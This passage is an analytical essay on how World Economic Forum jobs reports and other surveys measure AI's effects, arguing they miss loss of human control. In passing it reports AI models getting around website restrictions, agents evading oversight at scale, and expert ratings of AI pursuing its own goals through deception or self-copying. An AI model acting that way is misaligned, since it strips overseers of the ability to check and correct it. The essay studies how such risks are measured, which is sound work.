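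A few very large occupations also dominate the result. Farmworkers account for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs. The role already employs more than 200 million people, so a change of one percentage point in its projected growth changes the total by about 2 million jobs. The respondents are large companies, which may know little about the prospects of workers on small farms. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that agricultural workers gain only 12 million jobs in the 2027 edition. That is still the largest gain of any role, but about a third of the estimate two years earlier.

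### How much of the projection is about AI

The Forum also asks employers which trends are causing roles to grow or decline, and estimates how many jobs each trend will create or displace. In the 2025 edition, it attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million displaced ones to AI and information processing. The table compares the net figures for the main trends.

| Trend (2025 edition) | Net jobs by 2030 (millions) |
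|---|---|
| Broadening digital access | +10 |
| Growing working-age populations | +9 |
| Adapting to climate change | +5 |
| Trade restrictions, subsidies and geopolitical conflict | +5 |
| Ageing and declining working-age populations | +4 |
| Reducing carbon emissions | +3 |
| AI and information processing | +2 |
| Energy technologies | +1 |
| Rising cost of living | +1 |
| Slower economic growth | −1 |
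| Robots and autonomous systems | −5 |

AI therefore accounts for about a tenth of the 92 million displaced jobs and 20 million of the 262 million jobs in the churn figure. The figures in the table add up to a net gain of 34 million jobs, less than half of the 78 million total. Trends that aren't in the table, such as a greater focus on labour and social issues, may explain some of the difference. The Forum also says that many trends combine to drive some of the largest growing roles, such as delivery drivers.

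The trends also overlap. Employers expect fewer cashiers, and the Forum names digital access, AI and robots as the main reasons clerical roles are shrinking. A supermarket that replaces cashiers with a phone app that recognises groceries could reasonably name any of the three as the cause. The Forum's figure of 9 million jobs attributed to AI therefore depends partly on how employers label the technology.

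In the 2027 edition, AI became the largest single cause of both job creation and displacement. Gibson reports about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced, and the displacement figure has doubled since 2025. Part of the increase comes from wider coverage, but displacement by AI also rose from about 0.8% to 1.2% of the jobs covered. This comparison is rough because the two editions may define the trend slightly differently.

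The World Economic Forum projects that AI will add a net 0.4 million jobs, compared with 11.2 million from growing working-age populations and 10.1 million from climate and energy. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) fairly described AI's net effect as close to zero. An error of 3% in the estimate of either jobs created or jobs lost to AI would be enough to turn the small gain into a loss, so the projection doesn't reliably show whether AI will add or remove jobs overall.

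A net figure near zero can also hide a lot of harm, because a cashier who loses their job doesn't benefit when a company hires an AI specialist. Employers expect 11 million fewer cashiers by 2032, and Gibson notes that none of the similar roles in the survey is expected to grow. For a government worried about displacement, the 18 million figure is more useful than the net 0.4 million.

### The record since 2016

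The Forum has published six editions, and their headline projections differ widely.

| Edition | Projection to | Created (millions) | Displaced (millions) | Net (millions) | Companies | Economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 2 | 7.1 | −5.1 | 371 | 15 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 | 313 | 20 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 | 291 | 26 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 803 | 45 |
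| 2025 | 2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 1,043 | 55 |
| 2027 | 2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 | over 1,500 | 55 |

Changes in employers' outlook probably explain some of the swings in the projected totals, but the Forum has also changed what it counts. The 2018 and 2020 totals were for jobs affected by a new division of labour between people and machines, while the totals since 2023 include the effects of population growth, climate policy and the economy. The 2018 projection also left out farming, which provides the largest gains in the latest two editions.

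The number of jobs covered has also grown, from 673 million in the 2023 edition to 1.18 billion in the 2025 edition. The 2027 edition implies a base of about 1.5 billion, since the 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced total 345 million, or 23% churn. The net gain rose from 78 million to 89 million between the 2025 and 2027 editions, but fell slightly as a share of the jobs covered, from 6.6% to about 6%. A reader who compared only the net gains would wrongly conclude that employers had become more optimistic.

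Press reports tend to attribute all of the projected job changes to technology. For example, Catacora (2024), in *WEF Expects 23% of Jobs Will Change by 2027*, repeated the 2023 totals and wrote that AI and automation were the main causes.

The older projections are difficult to check. The first one ended in 2020, when the pandemic pushed the global unemployment rate to 6.6%, so a comparison with actual employment would mostly measure the effect of Covid-19. For the others, official statistics show how many people work in an occupation, but not why the number changed. A bank, for example, may have fewer clerks because it bought software or because it lost customers.

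A jobs projection is hard to refute even if it gets the direction of change wrong. Employers surveyed for the 2023 edition expected a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027. According to the World Economic Forum, global unemployment was 4.9% at the start of 2025, the lowest since 1991. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the unemployment rate covers everyone who wants work, while the forecast covered 673 million jobs and still had two years to run.

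A better test would compare each company's forecast with its own later headcount in the same roles. The Forum could collect both from companies that take part in successive surveys. This would show whether employers tend to overestimate growth and whether they predict some roles better than others. It would help readers judge how much to trust the next projection, though it would not show whether AI caused the changes in headcount.

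### Missing jobs in the United States

Recent American data on office work is gloomier than the Forum's projected net gain in jobs. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from people whom companies never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

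The report does not refute the Forum's 2025 projection, because the Forum's figures are expectations for 55 economies up to 2030, while the American figures describe what has already happened. A worldwide gain of 78 million jobs, led by farmworkers and delivery drivers, is compatible with a large loss of office jobs in the United States.

The Forum counts jobs as displaced only when employment in a role is expected to fall below its current level. Suppose a company has 100 analysts and would have had 120 in five years without AI, but AI lets it manage with 100. The Forum would record the role as stable, with no jobs displaced, even though the company would have 20 fewer analysts than it would have had without AI. If most of AI's effect is on hiring, the Forum's displacement figure will understate that effect.

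The trend can be misleading too. Office employment might have grown more slowly after the pandemic even without AI, for example because interest rates rose or companies had hired too many people in 2021. Part of the gap could also come from jobs that the statistics miss. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns that standard data can struggle to capture jobs emerging from new technologies. So neither the 1.5 million nor the Forum's 9 million directly measures AI's effect.

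*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a paper in the US Census Bureau's working paper series, found that employment at the start of their careers fell by 5 percentage points for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The earlier studies also found that employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed, so a projection of job numbers would miss most of that loss.

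In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. They give a range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly companies automate. They broadly agree with the Forum about the direction of change, since they think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. The Forum's headline totals, by contrast, are single numbers, which look more certain than a survey of about 1,000 companies can justify.

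### What a loss of control would do to the count

Displacement by AI is the only harm that the jobs projection counts. If employers expected AI to replace more of their staff, and their other views stayed the same, the projected number of jobs displaced by AI would rise, and readers could see why. The GRPS has no equivalent figure. The jobs figure doesn't measure worry, though, since an employer who expects to cut staff may welcome the savings.

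Other harms appear in the projection only if employers expect them to change how many people they employ, and they can appear as job gains. For example, a company that expects more attacks by criminals using AI may hire more security staff, and the Forum would count these as jobs created. Security management specialists are among the fastest-growing roles in both the 2025 and 2027 editions. The 2025 edition attributes much of that growth to geopolitical tension and part of it to technology. Some employers may have been thinking of AI-aided hackers, but the job numbers can't show how many.

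Fear of losing control could affect the projection in the same way. Suppose ten of the 50 companies that planned to cut claims handlers worried that they couldn't correct an AI system once it was deciding claims. If they kept their human staff and changed the role from declining to stable, the average decline would shrink from 15% to 12%, and the projected number of jobs displaced would fall by 300,000. The result would be the same if the ten companies had decided that the software was too expensive or that customers preferred to talk to a person. The same worry might also lead companies to hire people to supervise their AI agents, which would add to the jobs that AI creates.

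An actual AI failure would be just as hard to recognise in the projection. For example, Anthropic's Claude models got around restrictions on real websites, but this need not have created or eliminated any jobs. A much worse failure might bankrupt companies and destroy many jobs, but the projection consists of what employers expect, and few would plan their staffing around such a disaster.

A gradual loss of human control would show up least in the jobs projection. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers in both 2025 and 2030. In 2025 they read and decide each claim. By 2030 an AI system decides, and they approve each decision in a few seconds, without the time or knowledge to disagree. The insurer would list the role as stable, and the Forum would record no change. If the insurer instead cut the team to 50 people who could still overrule the system, the Forum would record 150 displaced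 jobs, although people would have kept more control. The survey separately covers how companies divide tasks between people and machines, but the answers don't affect the job count.

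## How the jobs reports describe AI

The jobs projection uses only some of the answers to the Future of Jobs Survey. One of the survey's five parts, "People and Technology", covers how far companies automate their work and how people and machines work together. Answers to this part could in principle show changes that don't affect the number of jobs, such as staff losing the authority to overrule a machine.

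### AI as a technology that companies adopt

The Forum asks employers how advances in nine technologies are transforming their business. In the 2025 edition, 86% of employers expected AI and information processing to transform their business by 2030, compared with 58% for robots and autonomous systems and 41% for energy technologies. The figure for AI ranged from 72% among energy companies to 97% in financial services.

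The category is broader than AI, because the World Economic Forum describes it as including "big data, VR [virtual reality], AR [augmented reality] etc." A shipping company that only expects to analyse its delivery records better would count towards the 86%. "Transform" also covers both harm and benefit, so an employer who expects AI to double sales and one who expects it to ruin the company can give the same answer.

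In the 2027 edition, 60% of companies expect AI to transform their business profoundly, and employers expect AI to have a use in 79% of job roles by 2032, according to the Chinese news brief *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (中财网, 2026). The share of companies was 86% two years earlier. Companies are unlikely to have lost interest in AI since then, so a narrower category or a different question is a more plausible reason for the drop.

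The Forum also asked employers how they planned to respond to AI. In the 2025 edition, 77% planned to train existing staff to work alongside it, 69% to hire people who can design AI tools and 62% to hire people who can work with them. Almost half (49%) planned to pursue new business that AI makes possible, and 47% planned to move staff out of jobs that AI will shrink. About 40% planned to cut staff where AI can do their work. Twelve percent chose the only other option, which was that the company had little exposure to AI.

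All of these plans adapt a company's staff or business to AI. The survey question offered no option for restricting the AI itself, such as testing it before use, limiting what it may do without approval, or keeping it out of some decisions. This is understandable in a question about workforce strategy, but a bank that hires people to check its AI system's lending decisions would give the same answer as one that hires people to produce marketing copy with AI.

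The Forum discusses some harms in the chapters, including accidents and displacement. It warns that generative AI can lead to bad results when workers unknowingly use it for tasks beyond its abilities, and that developers may concentrate on replacing human work, which could raise unemployment and inequality. According to Coursera data in the same chapter, individuals who take its generative AI courses have focused on foundations, including "trustworthy AI practices", while learners whose institutions pay for them concentrate on practical uses such as working faster in Excel.

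### The barriers that employers can choose

The World Economic Forum asks employers what will hinder the transformation of their organisation and gives them a fixed list of answers. The *Future of Jobs Report 2025* lists eight barriers.

| Barrier to transformation, 2025–2030 | Share of employers |
|---|---|
| Skills gaps in the labour market | 63% |
| Organisational culture and resistance to change | 46% |
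| Outdated or inflexible regulatory framework | 39% |
| Inability to attract talent to the industry | 37% |
| Lack of adequate data and technical infrastructure | 32% |
| Inability to attract talent to the firm | 27% |
| Shortage of investment capital | 26% |
| Insufficient understanding of opportunities | 25% |

None of the barriers that employers can choose from in the Future of Jobs survey concerns safety or oversight. Suppose a hospital puts off buying an AI system that reads scans because its doctors can't tell when the system is wrong. The hospital could choose "resistance to change" or a lack of infrastructure, but the Forum would be recording a reasonable precaution as stubbornness or poor equipment.

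The wording of two of the barriers also favours adoption. Employers can report a poor understanding of the opportunities but not of the risks, and the item on regulation treats it as an obstacle. An employer who wants stricter rules for AI suppliers could call the current ones "outdated", but most readers would take the 39% as a complaint about too much regulation.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* had a shorter list of six barriers, which also did not include safety. The barriers were skills gaps in the labour market and among leaders, recruitment, regulation, capital and, again, the understanding of opportunities.

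The same gap is harder to excuse in a question about AI alone than in a general list of barriers, which has to leave things out. In its 2024 Executive Opinion Survey, the Forum asked executives what would hinder businesses in their country from adopting AI. Half chose a lack of skills and 43% a lack of vision among managers. The other options were high costs (29%), poor fit with local business needs (24%), complex regulation (21%) and weak consumer demand (16%). Executives could not choose doubt about whether an AI system can be trusted, though that is an obvious reason not to buy one.

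### Tasks done by people, machines or both

The Forum also asks employers what share of their company's work tasks is done mainly by people, mainly by technology, or by a combination of the two. In the 2025 edition, employers estimated that people did 47% of tasks, technology 22% and the combination 30%. They expected an almost even split by 2030, with 33% for people, 34% for technology and 33% for the combination.

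The World Economic Forum expects the share of tasks that people do alone to fall by nearly 15 percentage points. It attributes about 82% of that fall to automation and the rest to people and machines working together. In insurance and telecommunications, automation accounts for more than 95% of the fall, while in healthcare and government nearly half comes from more joint work.

Employers in four industries (oil and gas, chemicals, electronics and financial services) expect machines to take over some of the work that people and machines now do together, as well as work that people do alone.

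People can do a smaller share of tasks without having less work. If a company completes 100 tasks today and people do 47% of them, they do 47 tasks. If it completes 200 in 2030 and people do 33%, they will do 66. The Forum makes this point and concludes that worries about people running out of things to do are misplaced. It thinks the harder question is whether workers will share in the income that machines produce.

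### Could the machine share warn of lost influence?

The share of tasks done by machines might indicate a gradual loss of human control as well as job displacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and a company that gives more of its tasks to machines needs people less. The Forum repeats its survey regularly, so it could track this change over time. A shift from joint work to machines working alone, as employers expect in financial services, looks especially relevant because someone who works with a machine can at least see what it is doing.

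However, "technology" includes every kind of machine. A dairy farm that installs milking robots increases the share of its work done by machines, but the farmer still decides how many cows to keep and whom to sell the milk to. People have handed work to machines for more than two centuries without losing control of their companies, so a rise in this share is weak evidence of lost influence unless the machines are also making decisions.

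The share also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. A property company might use AI for its invoices, photographs and advertisements while its managers set the rents. Another might do all its paperwork by hand but let an AI system set the rents and choose the tenants. The first company has the higher machine share, but its staff have more influence over what matters to tenants.

The category of joint work is also ambiguous. An insurer's staff could count as combining people and technology whether they investigate claims with AI's help or only approve its decisions. If they gradually moved from investigating to approving, the share of joint work would stay the same.

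The share of tasks done by machines is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company or industry, but it isn't a warning by itself. For it to serve as a warning, the Forum would have to ask about decisions as well as tasks. For a few important kinds of decision, such as hiring, lending and pricing, employers could report who has the authority to overrule the machine, how often anyone did so in the past year, and how long the company could keep working with the machine switched off.

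The answers would still need careful interpretation. If staff at a bank overruled none of 10,000 lending decisions, the AI system may have been right every time, or nobody may have been checking. The bank could find out by adding 50 deliberately wrong decisions to the real ones and counting how many its staff caught. If they caught 45, they could probably still control the system, but if they caught two, their approval would mean very little. Few companies would volunteer a bad result, although they might do so anonymously.

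Employers' answers about skills give a small clue about whether staff will be able to do this checking. The World Economic Forum scores each skill by taking the share of employers who expect it to become more important and subtracting the share who expect it to become less important. "AI and big data" scored 87 points, the most of any skill, while "quality control" scored 20 and "dependability and attention to detail" scored 12. Analytical thinking, which also helps people find mistakes, scored 55. The Forum doesn't list supervising AI as a separate skill, so readers can't tell whether employers are neglecting it or counting it under "AI and big data".

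### Four scenarios for 2030

The World Economic Forum's white paper *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (January 2026) examines how AI could change work by 2030, drawing on workshops with companies' chief strategy officers and other experts. It combines two uncertainties, AI advancement and workforce readiness. AI advancement, the pace and scale of progress in the "capability and autonomy" of AI, can be exponential or incremental. Workforce readiness, how many workers have the skills for an economy built on AI, can be widespread or limited.

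| Scenario | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | What happens by 2030 | What the Forum writes about oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | World growth approaches 10% a year; many occupations vanish and workers direct fleets of AI agents | "weakening control over AI agents" is part of a top risk |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Companies automate because they lack skilled staff; unemployment jumps and societies fracture | Some companies leave decisions to AI agents with little or no human oversight |
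| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | The "AI bubble" bursts; people and AI work in teams and productivity rises steadily | Relying too much on AI weakens human judgement |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | A few companies benefit from AI; others fall behind and inequality grows | Countries differ in their capacity to oversee AI |

The Forum comes closer to describing loss of control in its scenarios than anywhere in the jobs survey. Most of the passages on oversight are in The Age of Displacement, a scenario in which technology takes over more than half of all tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed industries. Governments there struggle to keep democratic oversight when autonomous systems make key decisions, which is a passive loss of control.

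The Forum blames weakening control over AI agents on a shortage of skilled workers, which suggests that training could prevent it. But control also weakens in the Supercharged Progress scenario, where skilled workers are plentiful, because AI becomes more complex faster than companies and governments can adapt. If that is right, training alone won't be enough. Yet the Forum's first strategic recommendation for that scenario is to redesign companies around networks of agents and "high-autonomy processes". It also recommends investing in AI governance but doesn't explain how a company would regain control of its agents.

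In the same scenario, breakthroughs have brought artificial general intelligence much closer, and "looming AGI risks" weigh on the long-term outlook and investor confidence. The Forum doesn't explain what the risks are, and it describes only economic consequences.

The Forum defines AI advancement as capability and autonomy together, which makes it hard to see a choice that matters for control, namely how much a model may do on its own. A company can use a very capable model only to answer questions, or let a weaker one send payments without approval. Autonomy depends partly on what companies allow, while capability depends mostly on what developers achieve. In the scenarios, both rise or stall together, so none describes a future in which AI becomes extremely capable and people deliberately limit its autonomy.

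The Forum tracks eight indicators across the scenarios. It measures AI capability by the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test with questions that combine text and images. The closest indicator to a measure of autonomy is the share of businesses scaling up AI agents, now 23%. The others are AI skills, productivity growth, unemployment, consumer confidence, wage inequality and the profit margins of large American companies. An increase in serious AI failures would show up only if it affected one of these indicators.

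The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, a shorter article for general readers, keeps the warning about a lack of oversight in the scenario The Age of Displacement. In Supercharged Progress, the most optimistic scenario, it leaves out the weakening control over agents and the risks of artificial general intelligence, which were that scenario's two clearest references to losing control.

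### What all four scenarios assume

In all four scenarios, AI displaces workers and inequality widens, although wage gaps narrow slightly among better-skilled workers in the Co-Pilot Economy. AI systems can also be biased or break down, but the Forum doesn't describe any that pursue something their owners didn't want. The closest example is the risk of "cognitive manipulation" in The Age of Displacement, but the Forum doesn't make clear whether people or AI systems would do the manipulating.

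Supercharged Progress would look quite different without this assumption. In the Forum's version, workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees". If one worker oversees 200 agents and each takes 150 actions a day, the agents take 30,000 in total. If one action in 10,000 gets around a restriction, as Anthropic's models did on real websites in 2026, there will be three violations a day. A worker who can check 300 actions a day, or 1%, will catch about one violation a month, after roughly 100 have happened.

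More training would help her little, because she is short of time, not skill. Her company could use a second AI system to check the agents, but she would have to trust that system, which might share their faults. If the company let its agents do only as much as people could check, it would give up much of the expected growth. An economy full of such companies would resemble the Co-Pilot Economy, despite having far more capable AI.

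If companies didn't slow down, productivity, profits and unemployment could match the Forum's figures for Supercharged Progress until something went badly wrong. The best preparation would then be to keep enough staff who can take the work back and make sure someone can stop the agents quickly. The Forum includes neither among the "no-regret" strategies it recommends for all four futures. It does advise companies to adopt ethical guardrails and to start with small, low-risk experiments, which would limit the damage from early failures. But it also advises them to invest in workflows that use agents, whichever scenario comes true.

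A variation on the two exponential scenarios would have been enough to cover unreliable agents, because they matter most when AI advances quickly. Adding them as a third uncertainty would have turned four scenarios into eight, which the Forum could reasonably say is too many for a short paper aimed at strategists.

### What executives expect AI to do

In the white paper, the World Economic Forum also reports which effects executives expected AI to have in the 2024 Executive Opinion Survey. Respondents chose from a list of eight and could evidently pick more than one, since the percentages add up to almost 250.

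| AI will... | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| displace a large number of existing jobs | 54.3% |
| increase businesses' profit margins | 44.6% |
| make goods and services more accessible | 37.0% |
| make goods and services more affordable | 30.0% |
| exacerbate industry concentration | about 24% |
| create a large number of new jobs | about 24% |
| exacerbate discrimination against specific groups | 21.4% |
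| lead to higher wages | 12.1% |

More than twice as many executives expected AI to displace many jobs as expected it to create many, while the 2025 jobs projection has AI creating slightly more jobs than it displaces. Both can be right, because the executives said whether they expected a large effect, and the projection estimates the size of the effect.

Three of the eight effects are harms: job loss, concentration and discrimination. None concerns safety, misuse or control, so executives who expected AI to cause a wave of fraud or make irreversible decisions could not report that here. In the same survey's question about national risks, the only AI option was the general AI item.

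### The case for a labour report

The Future of Jobs Report can reasonably limit itself to employment. The executives who answer the Future of Jobs Survey know whom they plan to hire but may have no idea whether a supplier's AI system would resist being shut down, so asking them about it would probably produce guesses. The Forum also covers global dangers in a separate report, the Global Risks Report.

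This is a good defence of the jobs projection and most of the survey. It is weaker for questions about oversight at work, because whether a loan officer may overrule a machine is part of her job. The Forum already asks how companies divide tasks between people and technology, and it could ask who makes the final decision while keeping to labour issues. The defence is also weaker for the question to executives, which covers prices, discrimination and industry concentration as well as jobs. The Forum labels the chart of their answers as the business community's perception of "the impact of AI", a much broader subject than work.

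The defence fails when people quote the figures as a general verdict on AI. Euronews reported in a headline that the Forum projects 89 million more jobs "despite AI disruption". Someone who read only the headline would miss the article's account of AI's small net effect, and could conclude that AI had turned out to be harmless. Even a reliable forecast of large job gains from AI would not be evidence about its other dangers.

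The Forum sometimes invites this reading too. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) introduces the white paper's scenarios as "Four possible AI futures for businesses and talent". The phrase "for businesses and talent" limits the claim to work, but "Four possible AI futures" is easier to remember. The Forum writes on the publication page for *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* that the paper will help leaders "stress-test assumptions". A company that used it this way would test its assumptions about skills and the speed of AI progress, but not the assumption that its AI systems will do what it wants.

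## Surveys and assessments that name loss of control

The Forum doesn't directly ask people in either report whether they fear losing control over AI. Other organisations have asked more specific questions, and their results show how much the answers depend on the wording.

### The United Nations' 28 risks

The United Nations' Global Risk Report is the closest match to the GRPS. For the 2026 edition, published in September, the UN surveyed about 1,300 people from government, international organisations, business, civil society and academia in 155 countries. The UN published definitions of its 28 risks with the first edition, which used survey answers from February to May 2024.

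The UN's definition of "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" strongly resembles the Forum's. It covers "adverse effects, whether intentional or unintentional" of progress in AI and related capabilities. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because the UN drew up its list after reviewing more than 40 earlier risk reports. The UN's definition is even broader, since it includes other frontier technologies. It also lists "societies" among those harmed, which fits a gradual loss of control better than the Forum's list of individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies. But none of its four examples (inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation) concerns control, so the UN report does not name loss of control either.

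Unlike the Forum, the UN asks separately how likely each risk is by 2050 and how severe it would be if it occurred. It then combines the two answers into an importance score.

The UN also asks when each risk will do significant harm to a large part of humanity. The options are already, in 1–7 years, in 8–15 years, in 16–25 years, and after 2050. In 2024, 42% chose 1–7 years for AI, more than chose it for any other risk, while 84% thought misinformation was already doing such harm. Since misinformation is one of the UN's examples of AI harm, many respondents must have had other harms in mind when they answered about AI, or thought that AI contributed little to misinformation, but the answers don't show which.

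In 2024, AI ranked 17th and "Technology-Driven Power Concentration" 19th. The United Nations found that concern about both "rose sharply" by 2026. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). Two years earlier, AI had been in the top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. The GRPS ranks for AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the two organisations ask different people different questions, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong.

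Respondents also rated how well international institutions could cope with each risk. Xinhua reported that in 2026 AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness and power concentration ranked 22nd. AI was 21st in the 2024 results. The drop may be due to chance, because in that part of the 2024 survey the UN asked each person about only five randomly chosen risks, which left about 200 answers per risk.

The UN's separate item on power concentration improves on the Forum's broader one. Its definition refers to power "in the hands of private companies", so respondents who fear that a few AI companies will dominate the economy can say so, and a rise in that fear would be fairly easy to recognise. But the item is about some people having too much control over others, so respondents cannot use it to express the worry that people will have too little control over machines.

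### Experts who rated 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed survey at almost the same time as the Forum's. Between September and November 2025, they questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds, and members can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons.

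MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the 24 items on the list, all of which are about AI. Two of them cover loss of control. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" includes systems that use deception to seek power or copy themselves, which is close to active loss of control. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes people delegating key decisions to AI until they are disempowered, which is close to passive loss of control. Job loss, false information, cyberattacks and power concentration are separate items.

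For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps.

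| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts estimate an 11% chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment if practical safeguards are in place, slightly higher than their estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. The Forum's ranking does not allow this comparison.

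The comparison is rough, however. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so a moderate rise in unemployment could count as a catastrophe, alongside a war that kills millions. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may also be more worried than other specialists.

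Even with the items separated, neither of the two closest to loss of control ranked in the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. There was little agreement on the top risks, since none was chosen by more than about a quarter of the experts.

One of the 24 items, "dangerous capabilities", is a catch-all. It covers skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from criminals, a system with its own goals or a malfunction. It has the highest estimated chance of catastrophe in the table, and part of that surely reflects fear of losing control. Measuring that fear exactly would require dividing the item further.

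### Asking researchers about extinction

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 and published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers. They asked many of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

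This wording includes disempowerment as well as death, so it covers a permanent loss of control in which people survive. It doesn't distinguish between those two outcomes. It also covers extinction through misuse, such as an engineered disease, so a researcher who answers 5% might be thinking mainly of terrorists.

Grace and colleagues asked another group a narrower question, about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%, both higher than for the broader question. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Some of the gap may be chance, because different people answered the two questions, but it's more likely that naming a cause made it easier to imagine. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad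 as extinction also varied with the wording, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the range as 37.8% to 51.4%.

The choice of respondents matters even more. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience a version of the broad question, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. People who come to an event on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The organisers also added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded", and had the audience choose from ranges, whereas the researchers had typed a number.

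*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability for the same outcome as in the researchers' survey, then chose the most likely main cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control. This is weak evidence about the danger, because language models learn from what people write, and much of the writing on AI and extinction is about loss of control. The two-step design is more useful than the result, because it shows which cause each respondent's number is mostly about, and readers of the GRPS don't have that information.

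### Forecasts of deaths and damage

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

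| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

The forecasting question measures catastrophe by deaths, which are easier to verify than loss of control. In 2050, researchers could count the dead and score the forecasts, but they might argue for years over whether people were still in charge. However, the question leaves out any loss of control in which nobody dies. If people became richer than ever but had little say over their governments or economies, as in Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment, forecasters who had said "no catastrophe" would be scored as correct. The question also counts a deliberate attack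 with an AI-designed virus, even if people never lost control of AI.

The panel also estimated the chance of a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Most forecasters expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems the next most likely source. Some of those errors might involve a system that its operators can't stop, but the categories describe where the harm would happen, so they don't show how many forecasters had loss of control in mind.

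In these forecasts the public was less worried than the specialists, but other polls suggest more public alarm. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a 2025 poll in which 46% of Live Science readers who responded wanted to halt AI development because of existential risks. However, the respondents were self-selected, and "existential risks" can mean misuse as well as loss of control.

A median can also hide wide disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

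### Official classifications

Government advisers and regulators already treat loss of control as a category of its own. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions. They classify scams and cyberattacks as malicious use, and effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. The scheme therefore separates a slow erosion of people's ability to decide for themselves from a system escaping its developers' control.

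*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a separate heading for assessing loss of control, which it defines as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This is a little looser than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

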